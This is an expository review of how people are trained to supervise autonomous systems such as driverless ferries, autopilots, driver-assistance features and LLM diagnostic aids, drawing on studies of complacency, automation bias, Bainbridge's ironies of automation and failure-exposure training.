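# Training People to Supervise Autonomous Systems in High-Risk Settings

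## What supervisors must do and which parts training can change

In human supervision of an autonomous system, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it, ready to stop it, correct it or take over. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff supervise chemical plants, and doctors check the output of diagnostic software. More recently, people have begun to supervise driverless vehicles, autonomous ships, and software agents that take many steps on their own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation must appoint and train people to do it.

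Supervisors spend most of their time watching a machine work correctly, and the few failures may be unlike anything they saw in training. Training can help when supervisors fail because they do not know the system or have stopped checking it, but not when they fail because the display showed nothing wrong or they had only seconds to respond.

### The job in four steps

Passenger ferries illustrate the supervisor's job. In Japan, the Olympia Dream Seto, which carries up to 500 people, has entered commercial service with an autonomous navigation system, according to *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (The Japan News, 2026). Crew members stay aboard to monitor the trips and respond to emergencies. In a demonstration in December 2025, the captain watched the route and the surrounding ships on a monitor and touched no controls. Elsewhere, companies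 are trying to move the supervisor ashore. In a trial reported by New Atlas, a centre in Trondheim supervised the ferry MF Estelle in Stockholm, some 600 km away. One person ashore may then supervise several vessels at once. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a small live sea trial in which five participants each played a captain responsible for ten ferries. They were told to monitor a vessel that showed an anomaly and take control if necessary.

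Suppose a supervisor ashore is watching three ferries. One is crossing a harbour at dusk, and a kayak lies ahead of it, low in the water. The ferry's software classifies the kayak as the wake of a passing boat, so the ferry holds course and is about a minute from hitting it.

The supervisor must first be watching the right place. With three vessels, that means looking at the right ferry, and at its forward camera rather than at the plotted route, which looks fine. The supervisor must then detect any anomaly, meaning any behaviour of the system or its surroundings that departs from what the task requires, whether or not an alarm sounds. Overlooking an anomaly is a miss, and mistaking a normal crossing for a failing one is a false alarm. Next, the supervisor must diagnose what is happening. The software may have detected the kayak and already planned a path around it, or it may have discarded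 the kayak as a wake. These cases require different responses, even though the camera picture is the same in both.

The supervisor's last task is to intervene, which requires choosing among several means. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes plans for the ferry milliAmpere2 that let an onboard safety operator hold the ferry in position, drop anchor, use the radio, contact the harbour and the emergency services, or steer by hand. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes intervening through the automation from controlling individual ship functions directly. In the kayak example, ordering the vessel to hold position may be quicker and safer than taking the helm after not steering all evening.

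Curry and Gai made a similar division in 1976, into detection, identification and correction. Gawron's 2019 review of research on failure detection, *Is Something Wrong?*, cites a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues. Pilots in that study who noticed an autopilot failure sometimes still named the wrong axis of control, disengaged the wrong axis, or switched off the whole autopilot.

A takeover is the passage of control from the ferry to the supervisor. It can begin with a request from the software or with the supervisor's own decision. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes vessels that navigate themselves and notify people ashore when they need support, which works only for trouble the software can recognise. When a request arrives, the software has already done the watching and detecting, so a trainee who has practised only requests has not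 practised finding problems unaided, as the kayak requires. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports an experiment in which each of 32 participants first answered a request and then had to find a critical event unaided, with 20 or 60 seconds available and one or three vessels to watch.

### Four kinds of anomaly

What a supervisor can detect depends on the cues an anomaly gives off, and these differ a good deal.

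| Kind of anomaly | On the ferry | Cues for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | The radar stops working and the ferry reports it | An alarm, a blank display, perhaps a sudden change of speed |
| Situation outside the design | A swimming race crosses the route, and nobody built the software to handle one | The scene looks unusual; the ferry may slow down or request a takeover, but need not |
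| Unreported fault (an "automation miss") | The forward camera freezes and no alarm sounds | Two sources disagree: the picture stands still while the ferry's position changes |
| Smooth, confident behaviour that is wrong | The software labels the kayak a wake and holds course | Nothing in the ferry's movement; only the scene outside, compared with the software's account of it |

The rows overlap, since a swimming race may well produce smooth, confident and wrong behaviour. For training, the cues matter more than the causes. When an alarm sounds, the supervisor has to respond to it. When the picture freezes, the supervisor has to make a comparison that nobody has prompted, and in the kayak case the supervisor has to doubt a machine that looks normal.

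Aviation experiments give some idea of how weak cues delay or prevent detection. In the study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, about 18%, but only 5 of 216 in which it pushed the aircraft slowly off course. Without a caution light, they took on average 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to notice the drift; a caution light reduced the misses. In a 1997 experiment that Gawron also summarises, Beringer and Harris gave 24 pilots several malfunctions in a simulator. The pilots reacted to a violent roll in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds, but took 12.7 to 263 seconds to react to a slowly drifting attitude indicator (the instrument that shows whether the wings are level).

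The difference in times between those two malfunctions comes from the cue. But times for the second malfunction also varied by a factor of twenty among pilots looking at the same kind of instrument failure. Some of that variation may come from where and how often each pilot looked, which training might change. None of these pilots was supervising a ship from shore, so their times do not apply to ferries.

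Confident errors are a particular worry with software that has learned from data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable hospital system that is given a case unlike those it learned from but still predicts a low risk of malignancy, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. The paper warns that this could happen but does not report how often it does. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that people put less effort into thinking of other interpretations when a recommendation reads fluently, especially if it comes from a large language model (software that produces text), and are then more likely to accept it uncritically.

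### Complacency and automation bias

Supervisors also miss things that are in plain view. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people sometimes do this even when other information contradicts the output. Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. For example, no alert sounds, so the supervisor never opens the forward camera. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when the software proposes a turn to port, towards the kayak, and the supervisor approves it.

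Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and bias and explained both mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Gawron describes, participants handled a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand and also had to catch engine malfunctions. They caught 70% when they ran the engine task themselves and under 40% when they only monitored the automation running it; the figure for pilots was under 60%. On this account, a supervisor can be complacent without being lazy, because people attend to tasks that give them something to do, and a ferry that steers itself seems not to need attention.

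Supervisors respond particularly poorly to the first failure after a long run of correct performance, and are especially likely to miss it. This is called the first-failure effect. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared wrong advice with missing advice at that first failure. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both omission and commission errors to automation bias, so the labels are not quite settled. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands but does harm when it falls, and more harm the higher it is.

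Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and bias in teams as well as individuals. Taken at face value this would make much of a supervisor's course pointless. I̶t̶

 is a claim about prevention, though, and a course that halved commission errors would not prevent them and would still be worth having. Simple practice, moreover, mostly means more hours with a system that works. A trainer can make the system fail on purpose, and experiments on that kind of exposure have to settle how much it helps. The review does count heavily against relying on long experience, or on a briefing that tells people to stay alert.

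### Sensitivity, criterion and transfer

A training school that wants to know whether its course improved detection cannot just count the anomalies its trainees catch, because a supervisor who stops every ferry catches them all. Signal detection theory deals with this by using two rates:

hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)

A correct rejection is a normal crossing that the supervisor rightly leaves alone. Researchers can use the two rates to measure sensitivity and the criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well a person tells failures from normal behaviour, and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before calling something a failure.

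Suppose a trainee reviews 100 recorded crossings, 20 of them with an anomaly. Before the course, she flags 15 of the 20 anomalies and 8 of the 80 normal crossings, a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Afterwards, she flags 18 anomalies and 20 normal crossings, or 0.90 and 0.25. The standard model treats the evidence from normal and anomalous crossings as two bell curves of equal width. On that model, both results put the curves the same distance apart, about two standard deviations, so her sensitivity, or ability to tell anomalous crossings from normal ones, has not changed. She catches more anomalies only because she has lowered her criterion and now flags crossings on weaker evidence. The school may welcome that if a needless stop does little harm and a missed kayak means a death. But her criterion may shift again on a real route, where prevalence (the share of cases with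 a failure present) is far below one in five.

Transfer is the use of a trained skill outside training. If a supervisor has practised spotting kayaks and then spots a paddleboard in the next harbour, that is near transfer. Noticing a frozen camera would be far transfer, because it looks nothing like a kayak. Negative transfer is when training makes someone worse at the job. For example, a simulator in which every anomaly sets off an alarm may teach a supervisor to wait for alarms.

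The 32-person vessel experiment recruited both ship navigators and video gamers. Both groups had usable skills, and neither outperformed the other. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference, so it is weak evidence for hiring gamers.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument about how automation affects the people who monitor it comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The five-page paper draws on process plants and flight decks, and reasons from other people's studies without reporting a new experiment.

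The designer regards people as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The supervisor is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the supervisor may have little support for doing them.

Once a process is automated, its operators no longer practice controlling it by hand. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people best retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected operators to retain little classroom theory without practical exercises. She also suspected that the automated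 plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which later generations would not have.

When a supervisor has to take back control, something is probably wrong with the process, so the supervisor needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. The supervisor also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over at once has no time to do this.

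Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can be used to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. And if the automation is used because it decides faster or better than people, a person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

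Experience in practice gives the half-hour limit some support, but a little evidence complicates it. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) reports that the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, in its July 2025 annual report, judged that people are poor monitors and find other things to do when under-stimulated. In the vessel experiment, however, monitoring for 30 minutes rather than 5 affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Bainbridge expected trouble to start only at 30 minutes, so the experiment does not show what happens in the third hour of a shift.

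Her remedy is training, but nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and for some foreseeable faults nobody knows how the plant would behave. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She therefore wanted trainers to teach general strategies by presenting trainees with unlikely events, known to the trainer but not to them, and having them solve problems with the information at hand. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

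Several testable predictions follow. Supervisors who are taught how a ferry works but get no practice should be able to describe it but not rescue it. Drilling responses to specific faults should help with those faults but do little for others, which require a general method of diagnosis. Skills should decay after the course unless supervisors keep using them. The first supervisors of driverless ferries, many of them experienced mariners, should do better than later supervisors who have never steered a vessel, so early trials may make the system look better than it is.

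*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to the standard tools of human factors engineering, including training. This might happen on the ferries if a company that had trained its staff well felt safe giving each of them ten vessels instead of three.

### Where training stops

Training can change what supervisors know, where they look and how they act under pressure. A trainee can learn that the software sometimes mistakes low objects for wakes. She can form the habit of comparing the forward camera with the software's list of objects every few minutes, even when there is no alert. She can practise giving the order to hold position until she can do it in two seconds. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists supervision,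 anomaly diagnosis and takeover among the core competencies of remote ship operators, and much of each can be trained.

Training cannot help supervisors notice a cue that never reaches the screen. If the camera cannot resolve a kayak at dusk and the software reports a wake, even the best-trained supervisor will see a wake. Automatic control can also hide cues. Bainbridge noted that when a controller keeps correcting for a fault, the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. These problems call for a better sensor or display, or a system that fails obviously.

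Time is a less fixed limit, because training shortens the time a person needs. Bainbridge thought heavily practised manual responses could "buy time" in failures of moderate speed, if operators trained often on a realistic simulator. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. A supervisor who first has to find out which of three ferries is in trouble needs some minimum time, and more practice won't help if the failure allows less.

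Supervisors also need controls that work. Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. They warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A shore-based supervisor loses those means when the link to the ship drops. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, simulated a sequence of emergencies on an uncrewed river ferry that included a lost link, a fire, an evacuation and a person overboard. Staff can rehearse whom to call when the link drops, but the ferry will stop only if its designers made it stop by itself.

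Employers can also weaken a working control. In *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, Aarset (2026) reports that Aalberg and Alsos, two researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, have asked whether penalties for taking control could influence safety decisions at sea. The question is still open. If such penalties do make captains hesitate, a course that teaches trainees to stop the ferry when in doubt will conflict with their employer's rules.

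## Explaining how the system works and where it fails

The cheapest way to prepare a supervisor is to explain the system. An instructor, video or manual describes what the machine normally does and where its designers know it fails, without the trainee having to experience a failure. Bainbridge expected people taught this way to retain little without practical exercises. Later experiments partly support her, but also suggest that the content of the explanation matters a good deal.

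An explanation should leave the trainee with a mental model, an idea of the system good enough to predict what it will do next. Suppose the trainee on the ferries has learned that a ferry always slows down once its software has registered a vessel within 200 metres ahead. She sees a kayak about 150 metres ahead, but the ferry is not slowing. Because she knows the rule, she can infer that the software has not registered a vessel there, and she can order the ferry to hold position. Without the rule, she would see nothing wrong, because the camera picture does not show what the software has registered.

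A mistaken mental model can also cause a miss. If she believes the software recognises everything that floats, she will take its steady course as a sign that it is accounting for the kayak. So the explanation has to cover both the rules behind normal behaviour and the situations where those rules fail.

### Telling people what the software weighs

An experiment on avoiding ship collisions gives some support for explaining the rules. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship online in a single session of about 45 minutes. As another ship approached, an automated aid named Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The rules of the road at sea favour turning right, to pass behind the other ship, but in some scenarios a left turn was better. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of the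 32 scenarios that required a turn.

Students in an earlier experiment with the same task had often rejected advice to turn left, apparently because it broke the rule they had just learned. Pharmer and colleagues therefore built the rule into the algorithm and told the new students that Caskade weighed the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and the rules of the road. The students followed correct advice to turn 72% of the time, up from 66% in the earlier experiment, and followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. A trainer would want both changes, because students who had only become more trusting would also have followed more of the wrong advice.

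There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Students were not randomly assigned to the old or new instructions, and the algorithm changed at the same time as the instructions. The students also saw a score after every trial, so they were learning from experience as well as from the explanation. The paper attributes the increase in compliance to left-turn advice, but it gives the earlier compliance rate for that advice as 63% in one place and 48% in another. The rate in the new experiment was 61%, which is an increase only if the 48% figure is correct. Even the students who knew which factors Caskade weighed followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

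In a second experiment, with 56 students, all were told about the three factors, and half also saw a figure for Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. This time the students could tell good advice from bad to some extent, following about 75% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. Seeing the confidence figure made no significant difference, although Caskade was wrong more often when its confidence was low. The figures ranged only from 65% to 80%, which may have been too narrow a range for the students to act on.

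### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Those students had a few minutes of instruction. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

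In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written patient cases) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and 22 to receive a set with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three other physicians then scored the reasoning without knowing which group it came from.

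| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The confidence interval is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and neither interval comes near zero. The averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group contained no error and some physicians never looked at the advice. If physicians in the second group did as well on the error-free cases as the first group did, they scored about 28 points lower on the rest. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

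Both groups had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial measures how vulnerable trained physicians remain but cannot show what effect the training had. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 30. The trial does show that physicians who have studied how to evaluate AI output critically cannot safely be left to catch its errors. These physicians also saw far more errors than most supervisors will. A supervisor who sees one wrong recommendation in several hundred has less reason to keep checking and may do worse.

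It would be easy to conclude that the course should simply have made them more suspicious. An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a reason to doubt this. Of the 58 trained physicians who completed it, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% per case and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. But the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it. They must have been passing over good advice, or spoiling it, and a general lesson in distrust would probably have made that worse. (Both groups had training here as well, so this trial is no better at isolating the effect of the course.)

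The group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), kept the training the same and changed what physicians saw on the screen. It tested a nudge, a small change in how people receive information that leaves them free to choose. All 72 physicians had AI training and worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups received them. One group also saw two cues. The first was the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

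Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is real but may be small, and it came on top of training. No trial has compared nudges with courses, so this result does not show that nudges work better. The 7.6 points also cannot be subtracted from the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the two trials used different chatbots and different physicians.

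The traffic light showed physicians which cases to doubt as they were deciding, which a course cannot do. It was more than a nudge, because it brought in second opinions that the other group never saw. Those opinions may be why it helped while Caskade's confidence in its own advice did not. The light would fail if all the models made the same mistake, and a supervisor who had come to rely on a green light would then find the error hard to notice.

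Medical students seem to have similar trouble after a shorter lesson. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate with the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Again, everyone had attended the lecture, so nobody knows how many would have become less accurate without it.

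### Drivers who knew the limits

Drivers supervising a car have much less time to think than people diagnosing a written case, and their errors are harder to blame on ignorance. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, using automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

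Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither these reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities prevented 21 of 76 drivers (28%) from crashing while looking at the obstacle. Ljung Aust (2020) reports the same numbers in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mismatched expectations. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because they expected the car to deal with it. They had been told otherwise before the drive, but half an hour of smooth driving had suggested that the car would cope. This suggests that a briefing may not be enough, even when it is recent and drivers are paying attention. However, most drivers did avoid the obstacle, and the 28% crash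 rate alone does not show how many more would have crashed without instructions.

The instructions may have had the wrong content. Most driver-assistance training teaches a list of situations in which the system will not work. Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez at the University of Toronto doubted that drivers could learn and remember such a list, so they tried stressing the driver's responsibility to stay engaged instead. In their 2022 study, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, 61 people watched one of two videos about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance. One video focused on the systems' limitations and the other on the driver's responsibility.

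Participants watched the same 16 dashcam clips before the video, after it, and again at least four weeks later. Eight clips showed situations in which a driver would have to take over, and eight showed situations that the system should manage. Participants said what they would do in each, and nobody told them whether they were right. The researchers could therefore separate sensitivity from the criterion, which most studies of training fail to do.

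The two videos did not differ in their effect on sensitivity. DeGuzman (2023) gives more detail in her doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. People who had never used these systems became better at telling the two kinds of clip apart, and were still better at the follow-up. People with experience of the systems did not improve. Both videos also made participants more ready to take over in general. The limitations video had a larger effect, leaving participants inclined to take over whether or not the clip called for it, but the two videos no longer differed in this respect by the follow-up.

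So part of the apparent learning was a shift in the criterion, as with the trainee who flagged more crossings without judging them any better. The limitations video also lowered trust in situations the system could handle, and 15 people who watched it complained that there were too many limitations. The study had no untrained group, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from seeing the clips again. But the experienced drivers also saw them again and did not improve, which counts against that explanation.

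DeGuzman then moved to a driving simulator, since what people say they would do about a video clip is a poor substitute for driving. Her 47 participants received either no training, limitation-focused training or responsibility-focused training, and then drove with an attention monitor that reminded them to look at the road. They encountered eight events in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision. Before each event, cues in the surroundings suggested it was coming. The training had covered only some of the events.

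DeGuzman found that when no cue was present, the responsibility group made fewer glances of three seconds or longer at a secondary task than the limitations group or the untrained group. The responsibility group also took over sooner than the limitations group, but no sooner than the untrained group. People who learned the list of limitations may have been slower because they stopped to check whether the situation was on it, though the experiment did not test this. With roughly 16 people in each group, the comparison needs repeating before anyone drops lists of limitations from training.

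Some of the responsibility video's benefits, such as more time spent looking at the warning cues, appeared for events that the training had covered, so they show near transfer at best. This also suggests that the two videos differ less clearly than their names imply. In interviews after the earlier study, 14 people in the responsibility group whose interest in the systems had not changed said they had learned about the sensors' limits, compared with one person in the limitations group. Several said they would text or eat less at the wheel because, for instance, the sensors detect things only within a limited range ahead. A fact like that explains many failures and may be easier to use on the road than a list of separate exceptions.

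An ordinary knowledge test would not reveal any of this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025) used two experiments to compare training that varied in content, style and mode, including practice in a real car on a closed course. Every kind generally made drivers' knowledge more accurate. If everyone does better on a quiz after any course, a training manager can't use that quiz to choose between courses. In a separate survey for her thesis, DeGuzman found that among drivers who had already used the systems, how much they knew about them had no significant effect on trust or intended reliance. If that holds elsewhere, supervisors should get the explanation before their first shift, when they have not yet formed habits.

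### Warnings and patterns of failure

The least specific lesson, that the system can make mistakes, is also the easiest to give, and it seems to do very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice plausible but false output from AI systems. In one, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice as readily as students who did not. In another, a lesson about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in it, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much.

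A third experiment, with 400 participants, tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words that the model was unsure about, and a format that made people work out the answer from the advice. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but as with the limitations video, people generally did not get better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants also grew more confident after relying on the system when they should not have. Many of these cues appear on the screen during use, so the results apply to training only by analogy, but there is no obvious reason why a warning would work better if it came a month earlier.

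Blanchard and colleagues report that when a model explains its answer, people rely on it more, whether the answer is right or wrong. Such an explanation makes a single answer more persuasive. A course should not count it as a substitute for telling supervisors what the system can sense or which rules it follows.

Descriptions of where a particular system fails have worked better. The review cites work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people high-level descriptions of a model's behaviour, including the kinds of cases it tended to get wrong. In three domains, people caught more of the model's errors and relied on it more appropriately. Such a description shows supervisors which cases to watch closely and implies that they can watch others less closely. But these patterns are hard to find. Blanchard and colleagues note that even experts in a field may struggle to identify where AI will perform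 poorly, as happened in a field experiment with management consultants.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) proposes a way to automatically find cases where people rely on an AI system too much or too little, and to turn those cases into lessons. People learn these lessons during onboarding, a short introduction to the system before they work with it.

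1. Collect past cases for which the correct answer and the model's answer are known, together with a record or an assumption of when people rely on the model. Convert each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together.
2. Search for a group of neighbouring cases in which people would do better by changing their habit, either by trusting the model where they now ignore it or by ignoring it where they now trust it.
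3. Have a language model describe the group in words. Look for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside that do not, and use these to sharpen the wording.
4. Assume that people will follow the new advice for that group, and search again for the group that would then add most.
5. Teach the groups one at a time. The trainee works on examples, learns whether the answers were right, and then reads the description and the advice that goes with it.

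The second step compares two counts of errors:

errors avoided = errors if people keep their habit − errors if they change it

Suppose that in 40 recorded crossings at dusk with a low object ahead, supervisors always accept the software's label, and it is wrong in 14. If they would have been wrong in only 5 by judging from the camera alone, teaching them to do so in these cases would avoid 9 errors. If they would have been wrong in 20, they should be taught to accept the label at dusk, however often it is wrong. A list of the software's limitations leaves out how often supervisors would be wrong on their own, so it may teach them to take over where they are worse than the machine.

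In the researchers' own tests, onboarding made people more accurate at spotting traffic lights in road images but brought no clear gain on exam questions. The lessons also include practice with feedback, so the gain may not come from the descriptions alone. The larger problem for high-risk settings is that the method finds patterns in recorded failures. A chatbot that answers thousands of questions a day will produce enough of these quickly, but a new ferry route may have none of the kind that matters, leaving the method nothing to analyze.

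Specific patterns of failure are therefore the best content for this part of a course. General warnings are the least useful, and long lists of limits fall in between because they mostly make people more cautious while causing more false alarms. The evidence for teaching patterns is still limited, according to Blanchard and colleagues, and most of it comes from people judging text or images at their own pace.

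A useful entry for the ferry supervisors would describe a failure pattern, a cue for spotting it and the action to take. For example, it could explain that at dusk the software may label a low object as a wake, in which case the ferry will not slow down. It would then instruct supervisors to compare the forward camera with the list of detected objects and hold position if something ahead is missing from the list. A short account of what the sensors can and cannot detect should accompany the entry, since it may help supervisors with objects that nobody thought to include. A supervisor who can recite all this may still, after thirty quiet minutes, look straight at the kayak and expect the ferry to turn, as many of the drivers on the test track did with the obstacle in their lane.

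## Letting trainees experience the automation's failures

The drivers on the test track had heard about the car's limits, but in half an hour of driving they had never seen it reach one. A trainer can provide that experience by making the automation fail during the course, when a mistake does no harm. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this idea in a series of experiments comparing people who had experienced failures with people who had only heard that failures were possible.

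### A simulated life-support system

The Berlin experiments used versions of AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes five subsystems that keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values within a target range without human help. Occasionally a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor breaks, and a value starts to drift.

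An automated aid called AFIRA looks for these faults. It normally raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The participant acknowledges the alarm, controls the faulty subsystem by hand for a while and sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

Participants can check AFIRA against the raw readings, but tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the last four minutes stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and disappear again after ten seconds. The clicks show the researchers who checked what, and when. Participants also have to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at random, so they must divide their attention between checking and these other tasks.

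AFIRA can miss a fault, which can lead the person supervising it to miss the fault too (an omission error). It can also detect a fault but misidentify it, which can lead the person to act on the wrong diagnosis (a commission error). Participants spent hours learning to find and repair faults by hand before they saw AFIRA, so they were better prepared to catch its errors than supervisors who have never done the job themselves.

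### Training with wrong diagnoses

In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, some participants saw AFIRA make wrong diagnoses during training, while a control group only heard that failures might occur. The participants who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not look at the readings any more often when AFIRA reported nothing, so they were still relying on it to alert them to faults.

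In a 2008 journal article, the same three researchers reported an experiment with 24 participants, who also checked more after exposure to failures. The article may be a fuller account of the same experiment, so it is safest to count the two as one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants in the 2008 article followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to show whether the extra checking prevented errors.

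### Training with unreported faults

Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which AFIRA missed faults. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. All the students heard that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training with ten faults, AFIRA worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it missed two faults and diagnosed the other eight correctly. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

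The test followed the same day and lasted 100 minutes. AFIRA handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Failure in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| First unreported fault | 80% made an omission error | 18.2% made an omission error |
| Second unreported fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 74% of all students made a commission error, with almost no difference between the groups | |

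The percentages for the first unreported fault mean that 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 exposed students missed it. That is 21 students, two fewer than the 23 in the analysis. Even if the other two had both been warned and had noticed the fault, 8 of 12 warned students (67%) would still have missed it. The difference is therefore large regardless of who is unaccounted for, although it rests on very few people.

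By the second unreported fault, the warned students had caught up. Presumably those who overlooked the first one eventually saw a reading leave its range and realised that AFIRA had not reported it. They seem to have learned about as much from that one surprise during the test as the others had from two in training. The benefit of the training was therefore confined to the first failure. This looks like a modest gain in a simulator, but a ferry supervisor may meet only one serious unreported fault in a career, and missing it could endanger the kayaker.

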